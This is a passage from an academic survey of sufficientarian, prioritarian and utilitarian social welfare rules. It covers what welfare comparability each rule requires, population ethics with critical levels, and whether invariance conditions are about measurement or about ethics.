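| Count those who have enough | x, 2 to 1 | y, 1 to 0 | Tie, 0 each | φᵢ(wᵢ), with a separate function for each individual |
| Reduce the largest shortfall first | x | x | x | φ(wᵢ), with one function for everyone |
| Minimise total shortfall | x, 0 against 3 | x, 3 against 5 | y, 10 against 11 | t + b(wᵢ − t) |
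| Double weight below the threshold | x, 1 to −1 | x, −6 to −7 | y, −20 to −22 | t + b(wᵢ − t) |

These four versions of sufficientarianism need neither a fixed zero nor a fixed unit, although common summaries say that sufficientarianism needs both. They need the threshold to mark the same level of welfare in every life, and the last two also need a common unit, whatever its size. The level of a neutral life matters only if we define the threshold by its distance from that level, for instance as 50 units above it. We then need both the zero and the unit to find the threshold.

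### Counting those who have enough

In 1987 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a doctrine of sufficiency as an alternative to economic equality. Economists usually read it as advice to maximise the number of people who have enough. To apply this rule, we need to know only whether each individual has enough in each option, so A's and B's scales have to agree only at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, and the numbers for A and B are (5, 4) in x and (1, 9) in y. Two individuals have enough in x and one does in y. This would still be true if we changed A's numbers to 500 and 3.9, and B's 9 to 4.01. But if we lowered both of B's numbers by 1, the options would become (5, 3) and (1, 8), and each would have one individual with enough.

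The rule needs so little information because most gains and losses don't affect its ranking. With a threshold of 4, it ranks (5, 4) and (50, 40) as equally good, which violates strong Pareto. A tie-breaker could correct this, but only with more information. Suppose that a rule is anonymous, so that (7, 6) and (6, 7) are equally good. If each person's scale can be stretched separately without affecting the ranking, we can change A's 7 to 8 and keep A's 4 and 6 the same. Then (8, 6) must also be as good as (6, 7). It must therefore be only as good as (7, 6), although A is better off in (8, 6) and B is no worse off. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) describes a refined rule that counts first and breaks ties by a second criterion, such as total welfare. Breaking ties by total welfare requires a common unit as well as a common mark.

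Counting can also give harsh results. With a threshold of 6, it ranks y, where A has 1, above x, where both individuals fall only slightly short. Alcantud and colleagues compare this to triage, and think it not so implausible to let one person live decently if the alternative is that everyone has a life hardly worth living. That defence works best if the threshold is low, but then most people are above it, and almost nothing that happens to them affects the ranking. A high threshold makes this easier to accept, but makes sacrifices like A's harder to accept. Alcantud and colleagues note, following the philosopher Paula Casal, that the simple counting rule cannot answer both criticisms at once.

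### Shortfalls and extra weight

Minimising total shortfall avoids some of the harshness, because it takes into account how far below the threshold people are. With a threshold of 10, suppose A falls short by 5 in x and 9 in y, and B by 6 in x and 1 in y. The totals are 11 for x and 10 for y, so the rule favours y. If we halve B's distances from the threshold, the totals become 8 and 9.5, and the rule favours x. The rule therefore needs a common unit for A's and B's shortfalls. Multiplying everyone's distances by the same positive number doesn't change the verdict, because it multiplies both totals by that number.

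A common unit and a common mark together also tell us who is worse off than whom. If A is 9 units below the threshold and B is 1 unit below it, then A is worse off. Together they amount to ratio-scale comparability, with the threshold in place of the zero. (Total shortfall needs this only for people below the threshold. Above it, any number will do.)

One rule reduces the largest shortfall first, then the second largest, and so on. This is leximin with everyone above the threshold treated as if they were at it. Like leximin, it needs no unit. It chooses x at all three thresholds, because A's shortfall in y is always the largest.

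Total shortfall agrees with utilitarianism when the threshold is so high that everyone falls below it, as in the last column of verdicts. At intermediate thresholds, it gives no weight to gains above the threshold. A rule that gives double weight to welfare below the threshold is less extreme. Its score equals total welfare minus total shortfall, apart from a constant, so it satisfies strong Pareto and continuity. The graph of its weighting function is two straight lines with a kink at the threshold.

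Some sufficientarians would rather avoid the kink. In *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006), Yitzhak Benbaji describes a weak sufficientarianism in which priority shrinks as welfare approaches the threshold, and reaches zero there. Another of his articles, *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, discusses a similar proposal: people have more priority the further they are below the threshold, and a utilitarian rule applies above it. (Benbaji rejects this as an account of the doctrine, which he thinks requires only that people below the line get at least some priority over people above it.)

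A rule that gives people gradually more priority the further they are below the threshold needs more information than a rule with only a kink at the threshold. Suppose that a small gain to someone who is s units short counts 1 + s times as much as a gain above the threshold. With a threshold of 6, x scores −5.5 and y scores −14.5, so x ranks higher. If we divide all distances from the threshold by 100, x scores −0.0303 and y scores −0.0213, so y ranks higher. Any weight that fades as people approach the threshold will produce a reversal like this in some case. If the size of the unit is arbitrary, someone 1 unit short and someone 100 units short must have the same weight relative to people above the threshold, so the weight cannot fade. The common summary is therefore nearly right for the gradual version, which needs a fixed unit and a fixed point, but the fixed point is the threshold rather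 than the level of a neutral life.

### When everyone's welfare doubles

All the transformations in the table keep the threshold fixed. Ordinary ratio-scale transformations keep zero fixed instead, which is a problem for any nonzero threshold. Nebel's example uses a threshold of 50 and a rule that adds up welfare above the threshold but gives some priority to the worse off below it.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Better option |
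|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare | (45, 45) | (60, 30) | Option 1 |
| Everyone's welfare doubled | (90, 90) | (120, 60) | Neither |

Before the doubling, both options have a total of 90, but the shortfalls add up to 10 in the first and 20 in the second. After the doubling, nobody is below the threshold and the totals are still equal, so priority for the worse off no longer applies. Multiplying every number by 2 has therefore changed the ranking. Only a threshold at zero would avoid this problem, because doubling zero gives zero.

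If we double everyone's distance from the threshold instead, the options become (40, 40) and (70, 10), with shortfalls of 20 and 40, and the first is still better. The ranking also stays the same if we only switch to a unit half the size. The threshold of 50 then becomes 100, so (90, 90) and (120, 60) again have shortfalls of 20 and 40. The verdict changes only if the numbers double while the threshold stays at 50, which would mean that everyone has become twice as well off.

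Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, makes a similar point with currencies. At 100 yen to the dollar, incomes of 1 and 5 dollars equal incomes of 100 and 500 yen. A rule designed for dollars gives the same rankings in yen if we convert the amounts before applying it. The standard invariance conditions don't allow this conversion, so they exclude sufficientarian rules. Sakamoto shows that these rules become available again if the conditions refer explicitly to the unit and the reference point.

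Nebel sees no reason why zero could matter morally and no other level could, even though zero separates lives worth living from lives worth not living. Sufficientarians believe that at least one other level matters morally.

### Absolute priority below the threshold

Rules that give extra weight to people below the threshold still allow a large enough gain above it to outweigh a loss below it. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, study rules that do not allow this. Under their axiom of absolute priority, an option that is better than another as far as the people below the threshold are concerned must be better overall, whatever happens above the threshold. If the two options are equally good for the people below, the ranking depends on the welfare of the people at or above it.

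The resulting rules first compare the sums of transformed welfare for people below the threshold, and consider everyone else only to break ties. The transformation is strictly concave below the threshold, so the worse off among the people there get priority. Unlike rules that count the people below the threshold, these rules satisfy strong Pareto.

Each person below the threshold lowers the first sum, and the rules also allow a fixed penalty for being below it at all. If we replace the concave transformation with plain shortfalls and add a penalty of c for each person who falls short, then with a threshold of 6 the totals are 3 + 2c in x and 5 + c in y. So x is better if c is less than 2, as under total shortfall, and y is better if c is more than 2, as under counting. Bossert and colleagues accordingly treat Frankfurt's rule as a limiting case of their own. They do not recommend it, because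 it violates strong Pareto and may favour a very unequal distribution when there is too little for everyone to have enough. Since c is an amount of welfare, a rule that fixes it at 2 needs welfare to be measured in a fixed unit.

Their rules also cover groups of different sizes, and for this they use a critical level, which is the welfare at which adding an individual makes an outcome neither better nor worse. They prove that it cannot lie below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the critical level is 3:

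1. Adding someone at 3 to a single individual at 2 makes no difference, so by strong Pareto, adding someone at 4 is an improvement. Therefore (2, 4) is better than (2).
2. Now compare (2, 4, 8) with (2, 9, 8). The people below the threshold are (2, 4) in the first and (2) in the second. By absolute priority, (2, 4, 8) is better.
3. But the second individual is better off in (2, 9, 8) and nobody is worse off, so by strong Pareto, (2, 9, 8) is better. This is a contradiction.

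If an extra life below the threshold could count in an outcome's favour, raising that person above the threshold would remove something good from the comparison of lives below it, which takes priority.

### Where the counting rule comes from

The results so far concern what each rule is compatible with. Alcantud and colleagues also characterise the counting rule. They measure welfare from 0, the lowest level an individual could attain, to 1, the highest, and assume separability and a weak form of Pareto, on which an outcome is at least as good if nobody is worse off. Two further axioms are more distinctive:

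- Prioritarian threshold: there is some level, between 0 and 1, such that it is better for everyone to be at that level than for one individual to be below it while all the others share some other level, however high.
- Absolute individual improvement: suppose one option is better than another, and we raise someone in the better option from below 1 to 1. The better option must then remain at least as good, whatever happens to that same person's welfare in the other option.

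Suppose the level in the first axiom is 0.5. Then (0.5, 0.5) is better than (1, 0.2). If we raise the second individual to 1 in both, the second axiom makes (0.5, 1) at least as good as (1, 1). By weak Pareto, (1, 1) is at least as good as (0.5, 1), so the two are equally good, and raising the first individual from 0.5 to 1 makes the distribution no better. By separability, this is true whatever the other individual has. A longer argument shows that differences below 0.5 don't matter either, so only the number of people on each side of 0.5 matters. Anonymity follows from the axioms.

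The rule depends heavily on the second axiom, which is hard to accept on its own. It can require a large sacrifice from one person so that another, already close to 1, can reach it. Alcantud and colleagues do not defend the axiom. They say that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable should reject the rule. They also derive counting from a principle with liberal roots, under which society should not reverse its ranking of two options to a person's disadvantage when only that person's welfare changes, and changes in the same direction in both options.

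Measuring welfare from 0 to 1 gives everyone a common mark at 0.5, but it does not show that people at 0.5 are equally well off. If the ends of each scale were the individual's worst and best available options, counting the people at or above 0.5 would have the same problem as relative utilitarianism: the ranking of x and y would depend on which other options were available. When z = (0, 24) is available as well as x and y, one individual is at least halfway up their scale in x and nobody is in y. When q = (−3, 3) is available instead, one is in x and two are in y. Alcantud and colleagues define the ends by what is attainable, not by what is on the agenda, but they acknowledge that defining a utility threshold that is comparable between people is complex.

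Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, define sufficientarian rules without using welfare numbers. Each person receives something, such as a bundle of food and clean water, and a rule is sufficientarian if it ranks outcomes by the number of people whose bundles belong to some "sufficient set". They derive such rules from symmetry (their version of anonymity), separability and an axiom they call sufficientarian judgment. This last axiom implies that if everyone has the same bundle and changing Alice's would make the outcome worse, then no change to Bob's would make it better.

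Suppose there were three grades of bundle, good, fair and poor, such that moving anyone up a grade was an improvement. If everyone starts at fair and Alice drops to poor, the outcome is worse, so giving Bob a good bundle cannot now improve it. But Bob's gain would have been an improvement before Alice's loss, and by separability, Alice's bundle should make no difference. So there can be at most two grades, and by symmetry, only the number of people in each grade matters.

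These axioms don't include a threshold, but they do compare individuals. Chambers and Ye point out that the axioms implicitly assume people with the same bundle are equally well off. In the earlier example, B has a disability and gets half as much welfare as A from any income, so an income of 25 gives A a welfare of 10 and B a welfare of 5. If that income counts as enough for everyone, both have enough. Income is easier to observe than welfare, but an income threshold can put people with very different levels of welfare in the same category.

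### Is every threshold arbitrary?

Critics object that there is no good reason to put the threshold at one level rather than slightly higher or lower. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, collects several replies. One is that the objection commits the continuum fallacy. Day and night are different even though no particular moment separates them. Another is that some aims can be met completely. People who are free from deprivation cannot become more free from it, so a threshold at that point marks a real change.

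Timmer favours what he calls political sufficientarianism. On this view, thresholds need not exist in nature. They belong in a theory of justice if we cannot say what people owe each other without them. A fair democratic procedure can then choose the exact level, provided that people can challenge it later. If it is unclear whether someone has enough, we can treat them as below the threshold.

A related objection is that nobody's claim to help should drop sharply at a single point. Timmer replies that many other theories have the same feature. Rawls, for example, gives basic liberties priority over equal opportunity, so people's claims drop sharply once their liberties are secure. But Timmer concedes that theories with a single measure of what matters can avoid such drops if they have no threshold. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, as described here, are such theories, so his reply does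 little to answer utilitarians or prioritarians who raise the objection.

The arbitrariness of the threshold is more damaging to some versions of the view than to others. Under counting, x is better than y with a threshold of 4, they tie with a threshold of 4.1, and y is better with a threshold of 5.1. Absolute priority is just as sensitive. With a threshold of 6, (6, 6) is better than (5.9, 100), but with a threshold of 5.9 the order reverses. Total shortfall is less sensitive, because raising the threshold by 0.1 adds at most 0.1 per individual. It favours x for every threshold between 1 and 8, and y for every threshold above 8. Having enough can differ from not having enough without a sharp boundary, as day differs from night, but someone who applies the counting rule still has to classify the borderline cases.

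In *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) study how a group could choose a threshold. They describe each person's situation by levels of several goods, such as health and education. A threshold may consist of several combinations of levels, and anyone who matches or exceeds at least one combination has enough. They show that if everyone has a favourite threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it, an odd number of people can choose a threshold by majority rule without giving anyone a reason to misreport their opinion.

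To rank outcomes by shortfall, Basili and colleagues also need a measure of distance. They count the steps between a person's combination of levels and the nearest threshold, so one step in health counts as much as one step in education. They stipulate this common unit, much as Edgeworth did with just noticeable differences. Dividing health into more levels would give it more weight.

Their method suits thresholds defined by observable goods. A vote can also decide how much welfare is enough, but to determine whether A and B have both reached that level, we still need a way to compare their welfare at the threshold.

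## What changes when the number of individuals can vary?

The sections above compare options in which the same individuals exist. Many decisions, from climate policy to copying digital minds, also affect who exists. Parfit argued that almost all social and economic policies eventually do so.

When we compare utilitarian totals for a fixed population, the origin of each individual's welfare scale cancels out, but it does not cancel for someone who exists in only one option. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, makes the related point that adding up gains and losses between two options requires each individual's welfare in both, so someone who exists in only one has no gain or loss to add.

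Unit comparability is then not enough for any reasonable rule, even if both options contain the same number of individuals. Suppose that x contains only A, at 5, and y contains only B, at 4. If it makes no difference who exists, A at 5 is as good as B at 5, which by Pareto is better than B at 4. So x is better. But unit comparability allows us to add 10 to all of B's numbers, which puts B at 14 in y, and the same reasoning then makes y better. As Blackorby and colleagues point out, a rule that satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto requires levels to be comparable once the population can vary.

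### Totals and averages

Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations of any size by the sum of welfare, also needs a fixed zero. It ranks one individual at 10 above two at 4, because the totals are 10 and 8. If we add 5 to every individual's number, the totals become 15 and 18, and the order reverses. A life at zero adds nothing to the total. Population ethicists usually assign zero to a neutral life, one neither worth living nor worth not living.

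Average utilitarianism does not need a zero level of welfare. In the same example, adding 5 to every number changes the averages from 10 and 4 to 15 and 9, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But everyone's welfare must be measured from the same origin. Suppose that A exists in both options and B only in the second. If we add 20 to B's number alone, the second option becomes (4, 24), and its average of 14 now exceeds the first option's 10. Average utilitarianism therefore needs full cardinal comparability.

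Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, show that avoiding impossibility results takes more information when numbers vary than when they are fixed. One of their theorems, as Nebel reports it, keeps full cardinal comparability and the other axioms of Maskin's theorem. It adds that for every group there is some level at which an extra individual makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Average utilitarianism is then the only possible rule. For groups of at least three, we can prove this in three steps:

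1. By Maskin's theorem, the rule is utilitarian for groups of the same size. Any vector is therefore as good as one in which everyone has its average.
2. Suppose everyone in a group is at 0, and adding someone at c makes no difference. If we double all the numbers, the group is still at 0, so adding someone at 2c makes no difference either. By strong Pareto, c and 2c must be equal, so c is 0.
3. Shifting the common origin shows that adding someone at any level w to a group at w makes no difference. Size therefore does not matter, and only the average does.

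The result is unwelcome because average utilitarianism implausibly implies that adding a life of suffering can improve a world. It ranks (−10, −8) above (−10), since the added life is less bad than the existing one. The added life does not count as bad in itself because the rule does not use the zero level that separates good lives from bad ones.

It also violates separability between groups of different sizes. Adding a person at 5 to a population of one person at 5 leaves the outcome equally good, as does adding a person at 0 to one person at 0. If the existing person's welfare were irrelevant, as separability requires, adding a person at 5 to one person at 0 would also leave the outcome equally good. (0, 5) and (0, 0) would then be equally good, which violates strong Pareto. Under full cardinal comparability, the stronger form of separability therefore leads to an impossibility.

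### Critical levels

Total utilitarianism satisfies the stronger form, but it favours adding any life with welfare above zero. It ranks 10,001 individuals at 0.1, with a total of 1,000.1, above ten individuals at 100, with a total of 1,000. It therefore implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any group with excellent lives, there is a better outcome in which a larger group has lives barely worth living.

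Critical-level utilitarianism, which Blackorby and Donaldson proposed in 1984, subtracts a critical level α from each individual's welfare before adding, so an extra life below α makes the outcome worse. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a critical level above neutrality. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it also means that adding some lives worth living makes an outcome worse. With α = 5, adding one life at −1 lowers the score by 6, while adding two lives at 1 lowers it by 8. The rule therefore ranks adding the one life not worth living above adding the two lives worth living, which population ethicists call the sadistic conclusion.

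In an example from Nebel, the critical level lies somewhere between 1 and 10. The table sets it at 5.

| | One individual | Two individuals | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare | (10) scores 5 | (10, 1) scores 1 | One individual |
| Everyone ten times as well off | (100) scores 95 | (100, 10) scores 100 | Two individuals |
| Original welfare in a unit a tenth as large | (100) scores 50 | (100, 10) scores 10 | One individual |

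In the second row, the extra life rises from below the critical level to above it. In the third row, only the unit changes, so the critical level becomes 50, just as Nebel's sufficiency threshold doubled when the unit halved. The rule needs a second meaningful level, because we cannot locate a critical level above the neutral level if the neutral level is the only one we can identify across lives.

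The formula for critical-level utilitarianism uses only the critical level and a common unit. Peter Hammond and Partha Dasgupta set the critical level at 0, which makes the number for a neutral life negative. The formula is then the same as total utilitarianism's. Both rules need the same kind of scale, but they put different lives at zero, and we can't tell from the welfare numbers which life belongs there.

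Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* derives total utilitarianism from assumptions about joining lives together. We measure length by laying rods end to end, and we might similarly measure welfare by imagining one life followed by another. A life is then at zero if it adds nothing when joined to another life. Nebel assumes that the ranking of outcomes has the same additive structure and satisfies weak Pareto, anonymity and a form of independence. It follows that adding an individual at zero makes no difference, and that total utilitarianism is the only possible rule.

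Defenders of critical levels can reject the assumption about outcomes. It implies that if (10) is better than (10, 1), it remains better when everyone lives the same life ten times over. Critical-level utilitarianism reverses its ranking in that case, as the second row of the table shows.

### Fixing norms

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson suggest supplying the missing information by choosing two norms, a neutral life and an excellent one, and considering only welfare profiles in which everyone's neutral life has the number 0 and everyone's excellent life has the number 1. Suppose these lives are at 20 and 70 on A's scale, and at −3 and 1 on B's. Then A at 45 and B at −1 are both halfway between the norms, and each gets 0.5.

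This requires only a cardinal scale within each life, because two fixed points determine the scale's zero and unit. Blackorby and colleagues prove that the resulting numbers are fully comparable, so we can apply any rule to them. Unlike the scores in relative utilitarianism, these numbers do not depend on which options are available.

The norms require us to accept two specific comparisons instead of a general method for comparing welfare. A's excellent life must be as good for A as B's excellent life is for B, and the same must hold for their neutral lives. Nebel objects that it is unclear how imposing a norm differs from assuming a more informative scale, or what justifies excluding the profiles that do not fit the norm.

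### Prioritarian rules

Adding a constant to the function g makes no difference in a fixed population, because it changes every option's score by the same amount. When the number of individuals varies, the constant is added once for each individual, so it can change the ranking. The Kolm–Pollak function −e^(−λw) is always negative, so if we add up its values, every extra life makes the outcome worse, however good that life is. Using 1 − e^(−λw) gives a neutral life a score of 0, but the rule then needs welfare to be measured with a fixed zero as well as a fixed unit.

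Atkinson rules with γ other than 1 still need only a ratio scale, since multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number multiplies every life's score by the same factor. The logarithmic rule, with γ = 1, needs more than a ratio scale. Nebel points out that it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) as equally good, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, but ranks (2, 2, 2) above (2, 2). Adding a life at 1 leaves the total score unchanged, so choosing the unit of welfare also sets the critical level.

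Putting the zero at the worst possible life would spare Atkinson rules from negative welfare, but Nebel shows that it leads to unacceptable conclusions about population size:

- If γ is below 1, every life above the worst possible one improves the outcome. With square roots, ten excellent lives at 100 score 100, but 1,001 lives at 0.01 score 100.1. Enough lives that are barely better than the worst possible life are better than any number of excellent ones.
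- If γ is above 1, every life makes the outcome worse. With γ = 2, the function is −1/w, so ten horrible lives at 0.1 score −100, but 10,001 wonderful lives at 100 score −100.01. Enough wonderful lives are worse than any number of horrible ones.

The logarithmic rule avoids both conclusions, because lives above 1 improve the outcome and lives below 1 make it worse.

Adler now prefers to subtract the score of a neutral life from everyone's score, with the neutral life above zero. This also avoids both conclusions, but it gives up the property that led him to Atkinson rules. Suppose scores are square roots and the neutral life is at 4, which has a score of 2. Then (9) is better than (9, 1), by 1 to 0. If everyone is nine times as well off, the ranking reverses, and (81, 9) is better than (81), by 8 to 7.

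Prioritarians could instead average the transformed numbers. A ratio scale is then enough for all Atkinson rules, and a translation scale is enough for Kolm–Pollak rules. But adding a miserable life to a group of even more miserable ones can again count as an improvement.

### Leximin and sufficientarianism

Leximin compares two vectors position by position, so it needs a way to handle vectors of different lengths. One way is to repeat each vector until both have the same length. To compare (4) with (4, 9), we compare (4, 4) with (4, 9), and the second is better. This method requires only level comparability, but it has the same defect as averaging. Adding a person with negative welfare can count as an improvement. For example, the method ranks (−10, −8) above (−10), because (−10, −8) is better than (−10, −10).

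We can also extend the shorter vector by filling its missing entries with a critical level. If that level is 5, comparing (10) with (10, 6) means comparing (10, 5) with (10, 6), so adding the individual at 6 is an improvement. If it is 7, the same addition makes things worse. This version needs no unit of welfare, but the critical level must represent the same level of welfare in every life.

Sufficientarian rules already have such a mark, the threshold. Minimising total shortfall needs no further information when numbers vary, since an extra individual adds their shortfall if they are below the threshold and nothing otherwise. For the counting rule, however, we have to decide whether to maximise the number of individuals with enough or minimise the number without enough. These are equivalent in a fixed population, but they can conflict when numbers vary. With a threshold of 5, (10, 6, 4)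 has more individuals with enough than (10) does, but also more without enough.

### Requiring a margin

The rules above rank every pair of populations. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, study rules that leave some pairs unranked. Their thresholds are margins by which one population's critical-level score must exceed another's for the first population to count as better, not levels of having enough. The margin depends on the difference in population size. It is zero for populations of the same size, which the rules rank by total welfare. To keep the ranking transitive, the margin for a difference of, say, five individuals cannot exceed the sum of the margins for differences of two and three.

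The table shows what happens when we add individuals to any existing group, with a critical level of 5.

| Individuals added | Change in score | Margin of 2 per extra individual | Constant margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 6 | +1 | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| Four at 6 | +4 | Not ranked | Better |
| One at 8 | +3 | Better | Better |
| One at 1 | −4 | Worse | Worse |

With a margin of 2 per extra individual, the outcome is better only if it scores higher at every critical level from 3 to 7. Bossert and colleagues prove that a margin proportional to the number of extra individuals is always equivalent to requiring a higher score across such a band of critical levels. They also show that the margin must be proportional if the ranking never changes when every individual in both outcomes is copied the same number of times.

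A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked can avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion without ever counting the mere addition of lives worth living as making things worse. With a critical level of 5, a margin of at least 5 per extra individual is enough to meet all three conditions. Given a weak assumption about trade-offs, a complete ranking that is utilitarian for groups of the same size implies at least one of these two conclusions.

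For a critical level of zero, Bossert and colleagues require only that the margin be positive for every difference in size, which is too weak. With a constant margin of 2, 10,021 lives at 0.1 are better than ten lives at 100, because their totals are 1,002.1 and 1,000. Adding enough lives will overcome any other constant margin too. To prevent this, the margin per extra individual has to stay above some positive amount however many we add. If the critical level is positive, a constant margin eventually fails the other two demands, so no constant margin can meet all three.

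Proportional margins can meet them, but they leave many comparisons undecided. With a critical level of 5 and a margin of 5 per extra individual, adding a million lives at 9 raises the score by 4 million, which is a million short of the margin, so the rule leaves open whether the addition is better or worse. The rule also needs more information than total utilitarianism, because it requires a critical level and a margin that is an amount of welfare.

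### Requirements compared

In the table, the size of a "fixed unit" matters, while a "common unit" can be any size as long as it is the same for everyone.

| Rule | Same individuals in every option | Number of individuals can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Common unit | Ratio scale |
| Average utilitarianism | Common unit | Full cardinal comparability |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Common unit | Common unit and critical level |
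| Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive margin | Common unit | Fixed unit and critical level |
| Atkinson, γ other than 1 | Ratio scale | Ratio scale |
| Atkinson, γ = 1 | Fixed zero in each life | Fixed unit and zero |
| Kolm–Pollak | Translation scale | Fixed unit and zero |
| Other smooth prioritarian rules | Fixed unit and zero | Fixed unit and zero |
| Leximin, repeating the vectors | Level comparability | Level comparability |
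| Leximin, filling the gaps | Level comparability | Level comparability and critical level |
| Counting those with or without enough | Threshold | Threshold |
| Largest shortfall first | Level comparability and threshold | Level comparability and threshold |
| Total shortfall, or double weight below the threshold | Common unit and threshold | Common unit and threshold |
| Weight that fades towards the threshold | Fixed unit and threshold | Fixed unit and threshold |

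## Are the invariance conditions about measurement or about ethics?

Several of the rules above need a fixed unit of welfare, and almost nobody thinks welfare has a natural one. Adler rejected Kolm–Pollak rules for this reason. His objection is decisive only if the sole purpose of an invariance condition is to keep a rule's rankings from depending on notation.

Suppose every welfare number doubles. Either everyone is twice as well off, or we are now measuring the same welfare in a unit half the size. Changing the unit should not affect which option is better, but doubling everyone's welfare might. Sen's *On Weights and Measures* (1977) examines how conditions in social choice theory exclude certain kinds of information from welfare judgements. In a passage that Morreau and Weymark quote, Sen observed that the standard framework treats the two cases alike. He thought invariance reasonable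 if only the unit has changed, but "quite a restriction" if everyone is better off.

Morreau and Weymark use a rule with a minimum acceptable level of welfare to illustrate the problem. If everyone reaches the minimum in both options, the rule compares total welfare. Otherwise it compares the worst-off positions.

| | First option | Second option | Minimum | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | First |
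| Everyone half as well off | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | Second |
| The same welfare as in the second row, in a unit half the size | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | Second |

Invariance requires the second and third rows to have the same ranking, because they describe the same welfare in different units. Independence requires the first and third rows to have the same ranking, because their welfare numbers are identical. Together, the conditions require the first and second rows to have the same ranking, although everyone's welfare has halved. The standard framework therefore excludes the rule.

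### What the conditions exclude

The same argument excludes many ethical views. Nebel takes one example from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who suggests that the badness of inequality may grow faster than the gap between people. Someone with this view might rank (0, 4) and (1, 1) as equally good, because the larger total makes up for the inequality. If everyone is 25 times as well off, the options become (0, 100) and (25, 25), and the same person might prefer the equal distribution because the gap is now 100. Invariance under ratio-scale comparability forbids this change in ranking.

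In Sakamoto's example, three people earn $10,000, $50,000 and $150,000 in one distribution, and $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000 in another. Society might prefer the second, because the first leaves someone too poor to survive. If all incomes were ten times as high, nobody would be poor, and society might prefer the first for its larger total.

Kolm–Pollak rules, critical levels above zero and sufficiency thresholds above zero all violate the same invariance condition. There may be good ethical reasons to reject any of them, but the lack of a natural unit of welfare is not a reason to do so if we can state these views so that their verdicts stay the same when the unit changes.

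### Making the scale explicit

Morreau and Weymark propose that a rule take two inputs, the welfare numbers and the scales that give them meaning. A scale consists of the possible numbers, their order and an interpretation. If welfare were life expectancy, one scale could be in years and another in half-years. A minimum of 25 on the first scale would be 50 on the second.

They also restrict the Pareto and independence conditions to comparisons on the same scales. Independence then no longer connects the first and third rows of the table, so the conditions allow the rule with a minimum level. We get a ranking of welfare vectors for each set of scales instead of a single ranking, and the invariance condition only specifies how to translate one ranking into another.

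This makes the condition much weaker. In Theorem 3 of d'Aspremont and Gevers, unit comparability, strong Pareto and anonymity lead to utilitarianism. In the new framework, if everyone uses the same scale, these assumptions require only that a rule treat individuals alike and rank an option higher when someone gains and nobody loses. Even Arrow's conclusion no longer follows, because with ordinal scales and no comparisons between individuals, we can start from almost any rule that takes at least two people's welfare into account. Morreau and Weymark explain that the interpretation of the numbers conveys information that people's preferences do not. If a 3 means "good" on both A's scale and B's, we know something about how A's welfare compares with B's.

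Nebel objects that Morreau and Weymark give up the search for one rule that works on every equivalent scale. This objection seems minor, since choosing a rule for one set of scales settles the rule for all equivalent ones. His other objection, in *Ethics without numbers*, is harder to answer. A teacher can write down what kind of work earns an A, but it is less clear what would fix the meaning of a welfare number. Morreau and Weymark acknowledge that there is no consensus about what welfare is, and simply assume that someone has adopted an interpretation.

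Sakamoto builds on their framework by applying every axiom on one fixed scale. Strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and Ebert's limited separability then allow any rule that applies an increasing function to the welfare at each position and adds up the results. The function can differ between positions. This family includes prioritarian rules. It also includes close approximations to maximin and to absolute priority below a threshold, if there are only finitely many possible welfare levels. Sakamoto acknowledges that fixing the scale is mathematically equivalent to treating the numbers as absolute. The invariance condition then excludes no rules, so only the ethical axioms narrow them down.

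### Treating welfare as an amount

Nebel's *Utils and Shmutils* keeps a single rule for all scales. He argues that the problems come from treating welfare levels as numbers. A mass of 5 kilograms is not the number 5. Multiplying 5 kilograms by 2 kilograms and then adding 3 kilograms makes no sense, although the numbers alone give 13. In grams, the same calculation gives 10,003,000, which has no useful relation to 13. Physicists avoid such results by keeping track of units, and Nebel thinks we should do the same for welfare.

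A threshold or critical level is then an amount of welfare, so the number that expresses it changes with the unit. The λ in a Kolm–Pollak rule also needs a unit, because the rule uses λw as an exponent and an exponent can't have a unit. λ must therefore be expressed per unit of welfare.

This explains why, with λ = 1, dividing all the numbers in x = (5, 4) and y = (1, 9) by 100 reversed the Kolm–Pollak ranking. If we only switch to a unit 100 times as large, λ changes from 1 per old unit to 100 per new unit, so the exponents stay the same and x is still better. The ranking reverses only if λ stays the same and everyone's welfare really falls to a hundredth of what it was. When we say that a rule needs a fixed unit, we should therefore mean that it refers to a particular amount of welfare, which can be stated in any unit.

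The logarithmic rule needs a similar correction. We cannot take the logarithm of an amount of welfare, only of its ratio to some other amount c. The choice of c doesn't affect the ranking if the population is fixed, but c is the critical level when population size varies.

Nebel compares Kolm–Pollak rules to exponential growth. Suppose trees start at 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for a year and another for two years, so their average height is 3 metres. Bob grows both of his for a year and nine months, and each reaches 3.36 metres. If all the growing times were twelve times as long, Ann's trees would average about 8.4 million metres and Bob's about 2.1 million. Multiplying every duration by the same number reverses the comparison, but that gives us no reason to think the year is the natural unit of time. The law of growth contains a duration, the doubling time,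 which we can express as 1 year or 12 months.

Adler asks what further information about welfare there could be once we know its levels, differences and ratios. Nebel replies that if everyone becomes twice as well off, the levels and differences change, though the ratios do not. Adler could insist that only ratios matter morally. That may be true, but it is an ethical claim that does not follow from the lack of a natural unit.

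### Doing without numbers

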